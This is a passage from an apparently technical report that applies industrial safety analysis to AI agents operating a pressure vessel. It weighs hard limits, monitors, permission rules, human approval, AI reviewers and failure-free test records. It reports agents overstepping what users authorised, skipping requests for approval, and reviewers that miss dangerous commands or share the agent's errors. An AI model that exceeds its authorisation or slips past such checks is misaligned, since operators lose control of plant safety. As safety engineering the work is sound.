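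### Working down from an aviation target

The formula converts a measured rate into a number of accidents. Aviation engineers work in the other direction, from a safety target for the whole system to a requirement for each component. The closest worked precedent for a learned component is Pai's neural network for spotting no-entry signs at airports. The system must miss a sign in fewer than 2 in 10,000 taxi operations, and Pai converts that target into a requirement for a single image.

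As an aircraft approaches a sign, the network examines 12 images in a row. Simple software then confirms the sign if the network has found it in at least six of them. The system therefore misses the sign only when the network misses it in seven or more images. If *p* is the chance of a miss in one image and the misses are independent, the chance of missing the sign is

P = Σ C(12, *i*) *p*^*i* (1 − *p*)^(12 − *i*), summed from *i* = 7 to 12,

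where C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of 12. This reaches 2 in 10,000 when *p* is about 0.124. Pai rounds down and requires a miss rate of at most 0.1, at which the chance of missing the sign is about 1 in 20,000. A network that fails on one image in ten, far too often to trust by itself, can therefore be part of a system that almost never misses a sign.

Pai also calculates how many test images would show that the network meets its requirement. A developer needs 26,393 independent images that represent real conditions to be 99.9 per cent sure that the measured miss rate is within 0.012 of the true one. This margin is half the distance between 0.1 and 0.124. The formula relies on almost no assumptions, so it may require more images than other methods. Halving the margin quadruples the number of images, which becomes forbiddingly large for targets near one in a million.

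The assumption of independence is doubtful, as Pai acknowledges. Consecutive images of one sign look much alike, and this network always gives the same answer to the same image. If fog or glare made it fail on all 12 images whenever it failed on one, then with a miss rate of 0.1 per image the system would miss one sign in ten, 500 times the target. Pai argues that independence can be assumed when setting requirements but not when checking them, so testers must run the whole system on realistic sequences of images and confirm that it meets the original target. The argument holds under that condition, but the per-image miss rate can never prove that the system is safe.

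If 1 per cent of the vessel agent's violations are hazardous, the budget allows about one violation in 7,300 tasks. To reach that level, a company could apply the method's voting step, running the agent three times on each task and acting only if at least two runs agree. If the errors are independent, this would cut a violation rate of 1 per cent to about 0.03 per cent, or one in 3,400 tasks, which is still about twice the permitted rate.

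The gain would probably be smaller in practice. When Zhang and colleagues repeated tasks, the same agent tended to overstep on the same ones, so two of the three runs would often agree on the forbidden action. Pai's network also has one narrow job, and its designers can describe the airports, weather and light in which it will work. A company can't describe the working conditions of an agent that takes requests in ordinary language in a comparable way unless it restricts the agent to a short list of tasks, such as small adjustments to one valve. The company could then test those tasks in the proportions in which they occur, and engineers could examine how each possible violation would affect the pressure.

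## How much credit other safeguards deserve

In the pressure vessel example, the agent caused about 7.7 dangerous events a year against a budget of 0.1, because no safeguard stood between its violations and the valve. To meet the budget, any safeguards the company adds there must together stop all but one in 77 dangerous violations. Software limits, permission rules, human approval and a second AI model could all help. A safety analyst has to decide how much of that reduction each can be counted on to provide.

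### Conditions for credit

According to the consultancy Primatech, layer of protection analysis credits only safeguards that are effective, independent and auditable. For an agent, these criteria amount to four conditions.

The safeguard must address the specific hazard. A cap on how far the agent can open the outlet valve does nothing if the danger comes from closing it. The safeguard must also act in time, so a review of the agent's log every evening gets no credit for protecting against a valve closure that morning. The company must be able to test the safeguard, for example by sending it known dangerous commands and counting how many get through.

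Finally, the cause of the agent's error must not also disable the safeguard. This is the hardest condition to check, because equipment that looks separate often isn't. HSE notes that control, alarm and trip systems may share an operator's screen, logic, power supplies or management. An agent and its safeguard can also rely on the same model, credentials or misleading document. Jo Fearnley of Jacobs Consultancy writes that many early analyses credited safeguards that would not qualify today.

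### Two checks with a common cause

Suppose two checks each miss 10 per cent of the agent's dangerous errors. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent. Now suppose a fifth of each check's misses come from a cause that defeats both. That cause alone lets through 2 per cent of errors. Each check also misses 8 per cent for reasons of its own, and these misses coincide 0.08 × 0.08, or 0.64 per cent, of the time. Together the checks miss about 2.6 per cent. In general, if each check misses a share *q* and a fraction β of those misses has a common cause,

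both miss = β*q* + ((1 − β)*q*)².

| Share of misses with a common cause | Errors that both checks miss | Dangerous events a year at the vessel |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 0.08 |
| One in 20 | 1.4% | 0.11 |
| One in 5 | 2.6% | 0.20 |
| Half | 5.3% | 0.40 |
| All | 10% | 0.77 |

Two independent checks would bring the vessel within its budget of 0.1 events a year, but not if even one miss in 20 has a common cause. Adding more checks of the same kind hardly helps. If all the checks share a fifth of their misses, a third check lowers the combined miss rate only from 2.6 to 2.05 per cent, and further checks cannot bring it below 2 per cent.

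### Hard limits and monitors

The easiest safeguard to credit is a fixed limit that doesn't depend on the agent's judgement. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for Britain's nuclear regulator, describes systems that remain safe whatever the AI component does. Conventional software might cap a value, or a mechanical stop might limit how far a valve can move. If the vessel's outlet valve could never close far enough to raise the pressure dangerously, the agent's violation rate would not matter for that hazard. A payment limit can protect a bank in a similar way.

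Adelard expects this to work only where the possible outputs are simple or physically constrained. If an agent adjusts several valves, every permitted combination of settings has to be safe. Safety alone doesn't justify using the agent, since a random number generator would be just as safe within the same limits. The company also has to show that the agent does the job better than conventional equipment.

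The credit depends on where the limit is implemented. In the plant's ordinary control software, IEC 61511 allows credit for less than a tenfold reduction, which would leave the vessel with more than 0.77 events a year. Separate equipment built to the standard could receive enough credit to meet the budget. The limit would have to stop 7.7 dangerous commands a year, so engineers would assess it by its rate of dangerous failures per hour. Even the weakest SIL 1 function, which fails dangerously about once in 11 years, would just meet the budget.

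Where no simple limit is possible, Adelard proposes monitors that watch the AI and step in when it approaches an unsafe condition. The designers first define a safe region, in which the system causes no hazard, and an effective region, in which tests have shown that the AI works. Normal operation should stay inside both. The report describes three kinds of monitor:

- An environment monitor checks that conditions and inputs are within the range for which the AI was designed. This is simple for a flow rate and much harder for a request in ordinary language. Software that learns to recognise unusual inputs from the AI's training data has many of the weaknesses of the AI itself, and Adelard advises against relying on it heavily.
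- A health monitor looks for signs of trouble inside the AI, such as low confidence. It is usually part of the AI or depends on its outputs, so it is rarely independent. Adelard warns against treating a confidence value as a probability or using it in a reliability calculation.
- A behaviour monitor checks the AI's outputs and blocks any that fall outside fixed bounds. It can be conventional software with its own sensors, which makes it the easiest of the three to credit.

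A monitor also needs a fallback when it finds a problem. At the vessel, it can safely close the inlet valve. In many other roles, no conventional system can take over the AI's work, so Adelard expects the monitor to hand over to a person. That person must be ready to act, and the analysis has to include the chance that they fail.

Nobody can list every sequence of actions a fully autonomous agent might take, so a monitor can often only react after the plant has entered an unsafe state. Restricting the agent to a few actions makes earlier intervention possible. Another option is to test the agent's plan on a simulation of the plant before carrying it out. This suits tasks where a good answer is hard to find but easy to check.

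### Permission rules

A permission system controls which tools an agent can use and what it can do with them. If the agent has no credentials for the shutdown logic, ordinary access control blocks its access, and a company can test that. The difficulty is turning what people want into rules that software can apply.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tests a system in which people write rules about consequences, such as "never delete anything", and a language model decides which tools each rule covers. On 120 tools chosen to include many difficult cases, the system failed to stop 14 per cent of those that a ban should have blocked. Referring uncertain cases to the user reduced this to 11 per cent. The vessel can tolerate a miss rate of only about 1.3 per cent, so using a language model to make these decisions would leave an otherwise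 reliable barrier not reliable enough.

Yan then tested the rules on people, using mappings checked by hand so that the language model's errors would not affect the results. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action individually. A second group saw only the actions that an AI reviewer referred to them. A third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence.

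Participants who set their own rules did worst, blocking about 40 per cent of the unrequested actions, compared with 60 per cent for those who reviewed everything and 54 per cent for those with an AI reviewer. The gap with the AI reviewer group could be due to chance after Yan corrects for multiple comparisons. The 16 "never" rules stopped all 31 unrequested actions they covered, but participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and usually said yes when asked. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group.

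Not all of these approvals were serious mistakes. For example, nearly everyone in all three groups let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. Still, a company that wants credit for a rule should write it as a ban and have software enforce it, because a rule that only requires the assistant to ask permission is no more reliable than the person who answers.

### Human approval

A common rule in process plants credits a trained operator with stopping nine in ten dangerous events, a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.1. The Petro Solutions, an engineering site, gives this figure for an operator who has enough time to respond. Operators also cause accidents, and *LOPA and Human Reliability* (Bridges and Clark, 2011) covers both their errors and their role as a protection layer. An operator who runs the process and also responds to its alarms can cause a dangerous event and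 be relied on to stop it. In a presentation, HSE's laboratory (HSL, 2016) calls it "problematic" to show that those two tasks are independent.

People who approve an agent's actions can catch far fewer than nine in ten dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who used the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. If the vessel's operators refused dangerous actions at the same rate, the number of dangerous events would fall only from 7.7 to 6.7 a year.

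The testers weren't working on their own code, which may have made them careless, and the company was comparing them with a product it sells. But the result fits what the company sees in ordinary use, where people approve 97 per cent of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, and after many harmless requests people stop reading them. The testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

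Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Adelard describes how it can develop when an operator sees the AI handle easy cases well and so trusts it on hard ones too, where it is less reliable. Too many false alarms have the opposite effect, because the operator starts to ignore the system even when it is right.

So the industrial figure of 0.1 should not be used for someone who clicks through an agent's requests all day. It might apply to an operator who sees a few requests a week, has an independent pressure gauge and could do the agent's job by hand. It may help to ask people fewer questions, each about a larger decision. Anthropic found that users rejected 39 per cent of its agent's plans, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests, although people can reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety.

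### Agents that decide when to ask

Approval also fails if the request never reaches a person. Many systems let the agent decide when to ask. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested this decision in 156 short scenarios. In one, a user asks an agent to clean up generated files. The agent can reasonably move a file to the Trash, but it should ask permission before deleting the file permanently. Three annotators judged what the agent should do in each scenario, and they often disagreed.

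When ten models judged a proposed action, they chose to act in 20 to 59 per cent of the cases in which most annotators would have held back. Across 48 of the scenarios, every model asked the user less often when doing the work itself than when judging a proposed action, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate fell from 47.5 to 4.2 per cent. The cause is unclear because the two settings differed in several ways, including whether the model saw the proposed action written out. Even so, a model's answers about when it would ask the user are poor evidence of when it will ask while doing the work.

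If an agent requests approval for half of its dangerous actions and the person refuses 60 per cent of those requests, approval stops only 30 per cent of the dangerous actions. Ordinary software, rather than the agent, should therefore trigger the request, for instance whenever a command would move the outlet valve.

Written rules helped a great deal. When Pochampally gave three of the models explicit policies on when to ask, they made the right decision at least 97 per cent of the time, and their few errors were unnecessary questions. This is a good reason to write such rules, but an analyst should count the benefit as a lower violation rate rather than as a separate layer of protection, because the agent itself still has to apply the rules.

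### A second AI model as reviewer

In the experiment with paid testers, Anthropic's automatic reviewer, a second model that checks the agent's commands, blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous ones, and its performance did not fall as sessions grew longer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's own explanations, so that the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision. This removes one way a single error could cause both models to fail.

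An earlier version of the reviewer missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9 and 30 per cent. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation, found a much higher miss rate on deliberately ambiguous tasks. Anthropic itself says the system should not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

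The reviewer works in two stages. A fast first stage missed 6.6 per cent of the 52 actions and blocked 8.5 per cent of ordinary ones. A slower second stage re-examines whatever the first has blocked and can release it, which cut false alarms to 0.4 per cent but raised misses to 17 per cent. Adding a second check reduces misses only if either check can block an action on its own, and increases them if both have to object.

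In most of the misses, the reviewer recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly took something the user had said as consent. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" some work has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the work's history. A second reviewer that reads the same vague request could easily make the same mistake, even if it runs on a different model. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) found that AI reviewers do better when the authorised scope is spelled out.

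The shared fraction β could be close to one for two copies of the same model, because they have the same training. It is lower for two different models, but perhaps not by much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent if they had chosen wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies. A reviewer that shares the agent's wrong answer will mark it as correct.

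The 60 per cent can't be used as β, because it measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. But *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found correlated errors between two different kinds of AI grader, and found that running one after the other gained little.

A company can measure how much two checks' failures overlap by giving both the same dangerous actions and counting those that both miss. Anthropic's published counts allow this for the testers and the automatic reviewer. The reviewer missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers caught six of those. Together they would have missed 110, or 10.4 per cent, compared with 11.0 per cent for the reviewer alone. The testers would have added little mostly because they caught few commands overall. But they also did worse on the commands the reviewer missed, catching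 5 per cent of them compared with 15 per cent of those the reviewer caught.

### Three separately certified layers

In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose a way to certify safeguards separately and then combine the results. They argue that no single check can make an agent safe, because the information it would need arrives at different times. Their example is a robot that a caregiver sends to visit three residents' rooms.

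Before the robot moves, the first layer checks its plan against the caregiver's request and the home's rules, such as not disturbing people during rest periods. The second layer checks current conditions and blocks a visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way. The third limits the robot's speed and force as it moves, and stops it if someone steps into its path. Each layer guarantees, with a stated probability, a condition that the next layer assumes.

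Each layer here deals with a different kind of failure, so all three must succeed, whereas in the common-cause table two checks looked for the same error and either could catch it. In the illustrative figures, the layers succeed with probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, so they fail in 5, 10 and 8 per cent of runs. In the worst case these failures never overlap and add up to 23 per cent, so the robot is safe in at least 77 per cent of runs. A common cause would raise the share of safe runs, because the failures would fall on the same runs.

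A more favourable estimate allows for earlier layers removing plans that later ones would have handled badly:

0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 ≈ 0.86.

Even then, one run in seven is unsafe. The inputs are only loosely based on published results, so the figure is a poor guide to what such a system could achieve, but the calculation does show how good each layer has to be. For the whole system to fail in fewer than one run in 1,000, the three failure probabilities must add up to less than 0.1 per cent, unless the failures overlap.

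Bensalem and colleagues also give a formula that they call a tighter lower bound, but it can exceed the exact value. It adds back the chance that each pair of layers fails together but leaves out the term for all three failing together. In their own example it gives 0.830, while the exact value is 0.826. Anyone who used it to certify a system would overstate the system's safety.

The proposal covers one agent at a time, so it doesn't check messages from other agents, which might contain false information or unauthorised instructions. If several layers use the same language model, a single fault can affect them all, and no one has a good way to measure how much. The layer probabilities have to come from records of the agent's runs, in which each step depends on the ones before it, but standard statistical methods assume independent observations. Bensalem and colleagues know of no method that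 handles dependence between steps, a shared model and several different layers at once.

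## How much failure-free evidence is enough

Suppose the vessel's agent completes 73,000 tasks in a year without a hazardous error. The budget allows 0.1 such errors a year. An agent that averaged one a year, ten times the budget, would still have a 37 per cent chance of making none in its first year. A year without hazardous errors is therefore weak evidence that the agent meets the budget.

### The rule of three

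If an agent makes a hazardous error with probability *p* on each task, and the tasks are independent, the chance that it completes *n* tasks without an error is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest error rate that is still plausible after a clean record, set this chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ *n* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

After *n* tasks without an error, an analyst can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is no higher than about 3/*n*. This confidence level means that if the true rate were higher, at least 95 per cent of trials of *n* tasks would produce at least one error.

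The vessel's budget of 1.4 hazardous errors per million tasks therefore requires about 2.2 million tasks without a hazardous error, which would take 30 years at one plant. Giving the agent ten times as many tasks would not shorten this time, because it would collect evidence ten times as fast but its permitted error rate per task would be ten times lower.

The wait depends on the level of confidence required. It would be 46 years at 99 per cent and 12 years at 70 per cent, the level that the car industry's standard uses according to Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use*. A good agent could also fail the test by bad luck. An agent that only just met the budget would have a 5 per cent chance of going 30 years without a failure, and one that failed a tenth as often would have a 74 per cent chance.

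If the agent makes a few errors, the same reasoning gives a higher limit. Analog Devices finds this limit using standard tables of the chi-squared distribution.

| Hazardous errors seen | Upper limit on the rate (95% confidence) | Tasks needed for the vessel | Years at one plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 2.2 million | 30 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 3.5 million | 47 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 4.6 million | 63 |
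| 5 | 10.5/*n* | 7.7 million | 105 |

These figures assume that the agent stays the same after each error, but in practice a company would try to fix the cause. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) compares a program that runs for 10,000 hours without a failure with one that fails ten times in that period and has each defect repaired. Neither program has any known defects at the end, but Daniels and Tudor would expect the second to have more failures in the next 10,000 hours.

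A company could get an answer sooner by counting violations, which are more common than hazardous errors. If 1 per cent of violations are hazardous, about 22,000 tasks without a violation, or less than four months' work, would be enough. But the 1 per cent is a guess, and counting violations misses hazardous errors that break no instruction.

### Tests that repeat themselves

Published tests fall well short of these numbers, even before allowing for repeated tasks. If the agents in AuthorizationBench had never overstepped in their 6,864 runs, the rule would give an upper limit of about 4 violations in 10,000 runs, or 32 a year at the vessel. However, all 24 combinations of model, effort and scaffold attempted the same 286 tasks. A claim about one combination could use only its own 286 runs, which would give a limit of about 1 in 100.

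Combining the runs adds little if different agents tend to go wrong on the same tasks. Statisticians often correct for this by dividing the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 24 runs per task and a correlation of 0.5, the 6,864 runs are equivalent to about 550 independent ones, and the limit rises to about 5 in 1,000. With perfect correlation, they are equivalent to only 286. The correction is approximate, particularly when no run has failed.

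Repeating a task with the same agent probably adds even less, because agents in this benchmark tended to overstep again on the same tasks. A tester who has time for another thousand runs should therefore use them on new tasks.

Those tasks must also resemble the agent's future work. Goldman and Tsotsos describe collecting everything a process produces as one way to get a representative sample. All the X-rays a hospital takes in a year can serve as a random sample of that hospital's X-rays, provided they change little from year to year. A plant could likewise log every task its agent performs, but the sample would represent only that plant.

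### The limits of testing

Two papers from 1993 applied this arithmetic to software that must almost never fail. One, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, or about one failure in 10 billion hours. Testing a single copy until it failed would take an average of 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would take an average of 114 years to produce the first failure, and one failure would still give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

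Repairing faults during testing doesn't solve the problem. Butler and Finelli used data from an experimental program that failed on 98 per cent of inputs after its first repair and on less than 0.1 per cent after its sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that reliability improves more slowly as testing continues because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. The remaining faults are harder to find, and removing each one helps less. In one system they studied, the total testing time after 40 failures was 22 times the average time between failures at that point, and after 130 failures the ratio had risen to 70.

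Littlewood and Strigini also calculated how long software that has not failed is likely to keep running without a failure. For an observer with no prior opinion about the software, a program that has run for *t* hours without a failure has an even chance of running for another *t* hours without one. Ten years without a failure at the vessel would therefore give even odds of ten more. The observer would need to see a billion failure-free hours before expecting even odds of another billion.

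The vessel's budget is much less demanding than these aviation targets. It allows one hazardous error in ten years, or about one in 88,000 hours, which Butler and Finelli would class as moderate reliability. They also identified an exception for systems that engineers can test much faster than inputs arrive in use. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough even for the target of one in a billion.

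An agent that does 200 tasks a day also accumulates evidence slowly, but running many copies of it is much easier than building many aircraft. If each simulated task took five minutes, 1,000 copies could complete 2.2 million tasks in about eight days. It is harder to write 2.2 million different tasks that match the plant's real work and to judge every run correctly. A grader that wrongly flagged one run in 1,000 would raise about 2,200 false alarms, and one that missed half the hazardous errors would double the number of clean runs needed.

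### The counts in IEC 61508

Annex D of IEC 61508-7, the part of the standard that describes techniques, applies the rule to the safety integrity levels. Its guidance is non-binding and covers existing software with an operating record. Daniels and Tudor reproduce the annex's table, which shows how much failure-free operation each level needs.

| Level | Demands, 95% confidence | Demands, 99% confidence | Hours, 95% confidence | Hours, 99% confidence |
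|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 300 | 460 | 3 million | 4.6 million |
| SIL 2 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 30 million | 46 million |
| SIL 3 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 300 million | 460 million |
| SIL 4 | 300,000 | 460,000 | 3 billion | 4.6 billion |

Three million hours is about 342 years, so even the lowest level is out of reach for a single plant whose function runs continuously.

These counts use the strict end of each band. For SIL 1, that is a PFD of 0.01, which requires 3 ÷ 0.01 = 300 clean demands. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) uses the loose end, so its counts are ten times lower. Analog Devices suggests that the strict figures may leave room for the other components of a safety function. A company that already knows its required PFD can calculate the count directly. The shutdown function in the earlier example, with a PFD of 0.004, would need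 750 clean demands. At one demand a year, that would take 750 years, although engineers could simulate most of the demands.

*Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) sets out conditions that a failure-free record must meet to count as evidence. The past inputs must have the same distribution as the future ones, every failure must have been detected, and each run must start from a known state. The environment must also contain no unnoticed influences. In one case, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on satellite navigation signals, but it stopped working properly soon after the assessors switched on a jammer.

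An agent that keeps notes from earlier tasks does not start each run from the same state, and it rarely receives exactly the same request twice. Annex D recommends the method for operating systems, but Ladkin considers it a serious problem that their sequences of inputs almost never repeat. His objection may be too strict. Pollsters can predict the votes of people they never asked if they choose their sample at random. Similarly, an agent's past tasks can be evidence about its future tasks if both come from the same source in the same proportions.

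Ladkin (2016) complained, in a talk also called *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, that Annex D had not changed since 1997. According to IEC, the third edition revises the annex's treatment of operating experience with new wording, explanations and examples.

### Starting with other evidence

A company rarely has to rely on a clean record alone. It may also have a safety analysis of the design or a mechanical stop on a valve. Bayesian inference combines such prior evidence with the record. Conservative Bayesian inference assumes the least favourable error rate consistent with the prior evidence. Ladkin and Littlewood mention work of this kind that combines an operating record with evidence that the software contains no faults.

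Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent confident, before the agent starts work, that the agent can never make a hazardous error. The assessor assigns the remaining 10 per cent to a hazardous-error rate just above the budget, because that unacceptable rate is the hardest to distinguish from zero. The odds in the agent's favour are then 9 to 1. Confidence of 95 per cent requires odds of 19 to 1, so a failure-free record must multiply the initial odds by about 2.1.

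Suppose an agent either makes 0.1 errors a year or is perfect. In the first case, it has a probability of e^(−0.1*t*) of completing *t* years without an error; in the second, it is certain to do so. A clean record of *t* years therefore multiplies the odds that the agent is perfect by e^(0.1*t*), which reaches 2.1 after 7.5 years. An assessor who starts 50 per cent confident that the agent is perfect needs 29 clean years to become 95 per cent confident, slightly fewer than the 30 required by the rule of three. An assessor who starts 10 per cent confident needs 51.

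The result depends on justified confidence that the agent is perfect, or at least much better than the budget. 90 per cent confidence that it only meets the budget is not enough. An agent just inside the budget and one just outside it would have almost the same record, so in the worst case the assessor's confidence would stay at 90 per cent however long the agent worked.

Littlewood and Strigini similarly conclude that an observer must start with very strong beliefs to be confident of very high reliability, because any practical test adds so little. They also doubt that formal proofs can fully justify such beliefs, because a proof applies to a description of the software and its surroundings, and that description may not match reality.

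Violation rates of 10 or 20 per cent in tests make it hard to defend even 10 per cent confidence that a language model without hard limits will never fail. The method is more useful for a simple mechanical or software limit around the agent, because engineers can examine every action the limit permits.

### Pooling a fleet

If 1,000 plants used the same agent, they would complete 2.2 million tasks in 11 days. Pooling their records assumes that every plant runs the same version on the same mix of work and records its errors. If plants notice only half of their hazardous errors, they need twice as many apparently clean tasks. Analog Devices lists several reasons why field records are incomplete. Backup equipment can hide failures, users may not report minor ones, and some units that seem to be in service are in storage.

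A fleet average can also hide dangerous sites. Suppose the agent makes no hazardous errors at 990 plants but averages one a year at each of the other ten. The fleet average is 0.01 a year per plant, well within the budget, but those ten plants each have ten times the budgeted rate.

*Assessing Critical SW as "Proven in Use"* (Ladkin, 2013) gives an invented example of how a change of surroundings can invalidate pooled evidence. A company's 100 temperature sensors have run for more than half a million hours in total without a dangerous failure, which by Ladkin's count is enough for SIL 1. A new customer then exposes the sensor to extreme heat for a few hours every day, whereas earlier customers did so only in emergencies. The heat causes new support chips to report several errors at once, and the software runs out of space to log them. The sensor then fails about every two weeks, although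 SIL 1 allows only about one failure in ten years.

Running many copies for a short time also covers fewer situations than running a few for a long time. Daniels and Tudor describe a program that fails on 29 February. If 1,000 copies had started on 1 March 2016, they would have collected 35 million failure-free hours by 28 February 2020, more than Annex D requires for SIL 2 at 95 per cent confidence. All of them would have failed the next day. Similarly, 11 days at 1,000 plants might include no hard frost and few restarts after maintenance. A company should therefore require a minimum period of operation as well as a minimum number of tasks.

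### Forecasting rare errors

Another approach is to look for signs of a rare error before it happens. A model's answers to the same request vary, so a request that seems harmless after one trial may produce a harmful answer once in 1,000 trials. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates this probability for each request in a sample, then extrapolates from the ten highest values to predict the highest value in a much larger set.

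The method assumes that each time the number of requests grows tenfold, the negative logarithm of the highest probability of a harmful answer shrinks by the same factor. Suppose the worst of 100 requests produces a harmful answer 0.1 per cent of the time, and the worst of 1,000 does so 1 per cent of the time. The negative logarithm falls from 6.9 to 4.6, or by a third. Two more tenfold increases bring it to about 2.0, so the worst of 100,000 requests should produce a harmful answer about 13 per cent of the time.

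Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, and 86 per cent of their forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the actual result. Across all the sample sizes they tried for this kind of misuse, 72 per cent of forecasts were within a factor of ten, and 34 per cent were too low. The forecasts were also fairly accurate for multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, but a model's answers to such questions may not match what it does in open-ended work.

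For the vessel, a company could test 2,200 tasks and extrapolate to 2.2 million, a thousandfold step and the largest that Jones and colleagues tried. A tenfold error in the extrapolation would be the difference between 0.1 hazardous errors a year and one a year. Testing each task 100 times would take 220,000 runs. If fewer than ten tasks ever produced an error, the company would need still more runs to find a pattern it could extrapolate. Jones and colleagues increased the runs per request from 100 to 500 in one experiment for this reason.

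These forecasts, like OpenAI's later ones from replayed conversations, also assume that the test requests come from the same distribution as later requests. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when users or attackers change their behaviour. An error whose trigger never appears in the sample, such as a particular fault during start-up, would not affect the pattern and so would not appear in the forecast. An alarming forecast is a good reason to keep an agent away from the valve, but no forecast of this kind can establish that the agent meets the budget.

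### Evidence after an update

All this evidence applies to the version that produced it. Daniels and Tudor hold that any change to the software restarts the count unless someone can show that the earlier data remains valid. The rule is this strict because, as Littlewood and Strigini explain, a faulty repair can make a program worse by any amount. The only way they see to gain confidence in the repair is another long failure-free period.

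With conventional software, engineers can sometimes show that a change is confined to one part. In Ladkin's example, the fault was in the sensor's logging software, which the company could separate from the software that processed the measurements. Nobody can yet divide a language model's learned parameters in this way, so a new model requires new evidence about all of the agent's behaviour. Tests by Qu and colleagues showed that a change to the instructions or the scaffold can matter as much. A company should therefore restart the count after a change to the model, the prompt or the tools, unless it has strong evidence that the change is harmless.

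New models arrive much faster than evidence about them can accumulate. Jones and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a paper from February 2025. By December 2026, researchers had published tests of at least three later versions (Sonnet 4.5, 4.6 and 5), about one every seven months. One plant completes about 43,000 tasks in seven months. If none of them involved a hazardous error, that record would support an upper limit of about five such errors a year, which is 50 times the budget. Collecting 30 years of experience in seven months would require about 50 plants to pool their records, and the next version would arrive just as they finished.

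A good record with earlier versions helps only a little. If a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it succeeds again at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) for someone with no prior opinion. After ten versions that all met the budget, there would still be a one in 12 chance that the next one would not. Reaching 95 per cent confidence would take 18 successful versions, or more than ten years at one every seven months. The company would also have to know that each one had met the budget, and no single plant could have established that in seven months.

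A company could avoid restarting the count by keeping one version for decades, if it had its own copy or a supplier willing to maintain one, but it would give up any safety improvements in newer models. If it does update the agent, it can keep its evidence about the mechanical stops and the shutdown system, as long as the update doesn't change how often they have to act. It could also repeat all 2.2 million simulated tasks in about eight days with 1,000 copies running at once, although the new version would still have no operating experience.

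## Whether a failure probability fits a system that changes

The budgets and tests so far have assumed that an agent has a failure rate. Some safety engineers doubt that software of any kind has one, and agents give them further reasons for doubt. The full objection runs as follows:

1. Software fails systematically, through faults in its design.
2. A failure rate describes a stable system with a stable operational profile, meaning the mix and frequency of situations it meets in use.
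3. An agent has neither. Its supplier replaces the model, its notes accumulate, and its users ask for new things.
4. A target failure rate for an agent is therefore meaningless.

### Khlaaf's version

Khlaaf made a large part of this argument about AI systems in general in 2023. Engineers developed methods for hardware that fails at random, such as failure modes and effects analysis, which examines how each part of a design might fail. Khlaaf argues that measuring software safety as if software failed randomly is technically infeasible and does not help find the design faults that cause failures. Machine-learning models are larger and less predictable than ordinary software, so these methods suit them even less. General-purpose models also have no declared operating conditions, so they have more possible uses and risks than anyone can evaluate.

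Even a perfectly measured failure rate would not show where the faults are. An engineer who knows that an agent makes 0.5 hazardous errors a year still doesn't know which tool or instruction to change. But a plant owner deciding whether to install the agent needs to know how often it will fail, whatever the cause.

Khlaaf also uses likelihoods, so the disagreement is about what evidence can support them. An illustrative table in the same paper rates the risk of a language model producing biased text as critical in severity and "occasional" in likelihood, a band from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10.

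### A fixed fault and varying inputs

In software reliability theory, software fails systematically but can still have a failure probability. Suppose the vessel's agent closes the outlet valve too far whenever a request to restart the plant comes with an outdated pressure reading. The error is systematic because it occurs every time those two things coincide, but they coincide by chance. If this happens in one task in 100,000, a task picked at random has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing the error. At 73,000 tasks a year, there would be an average of 0.73 errors a year.

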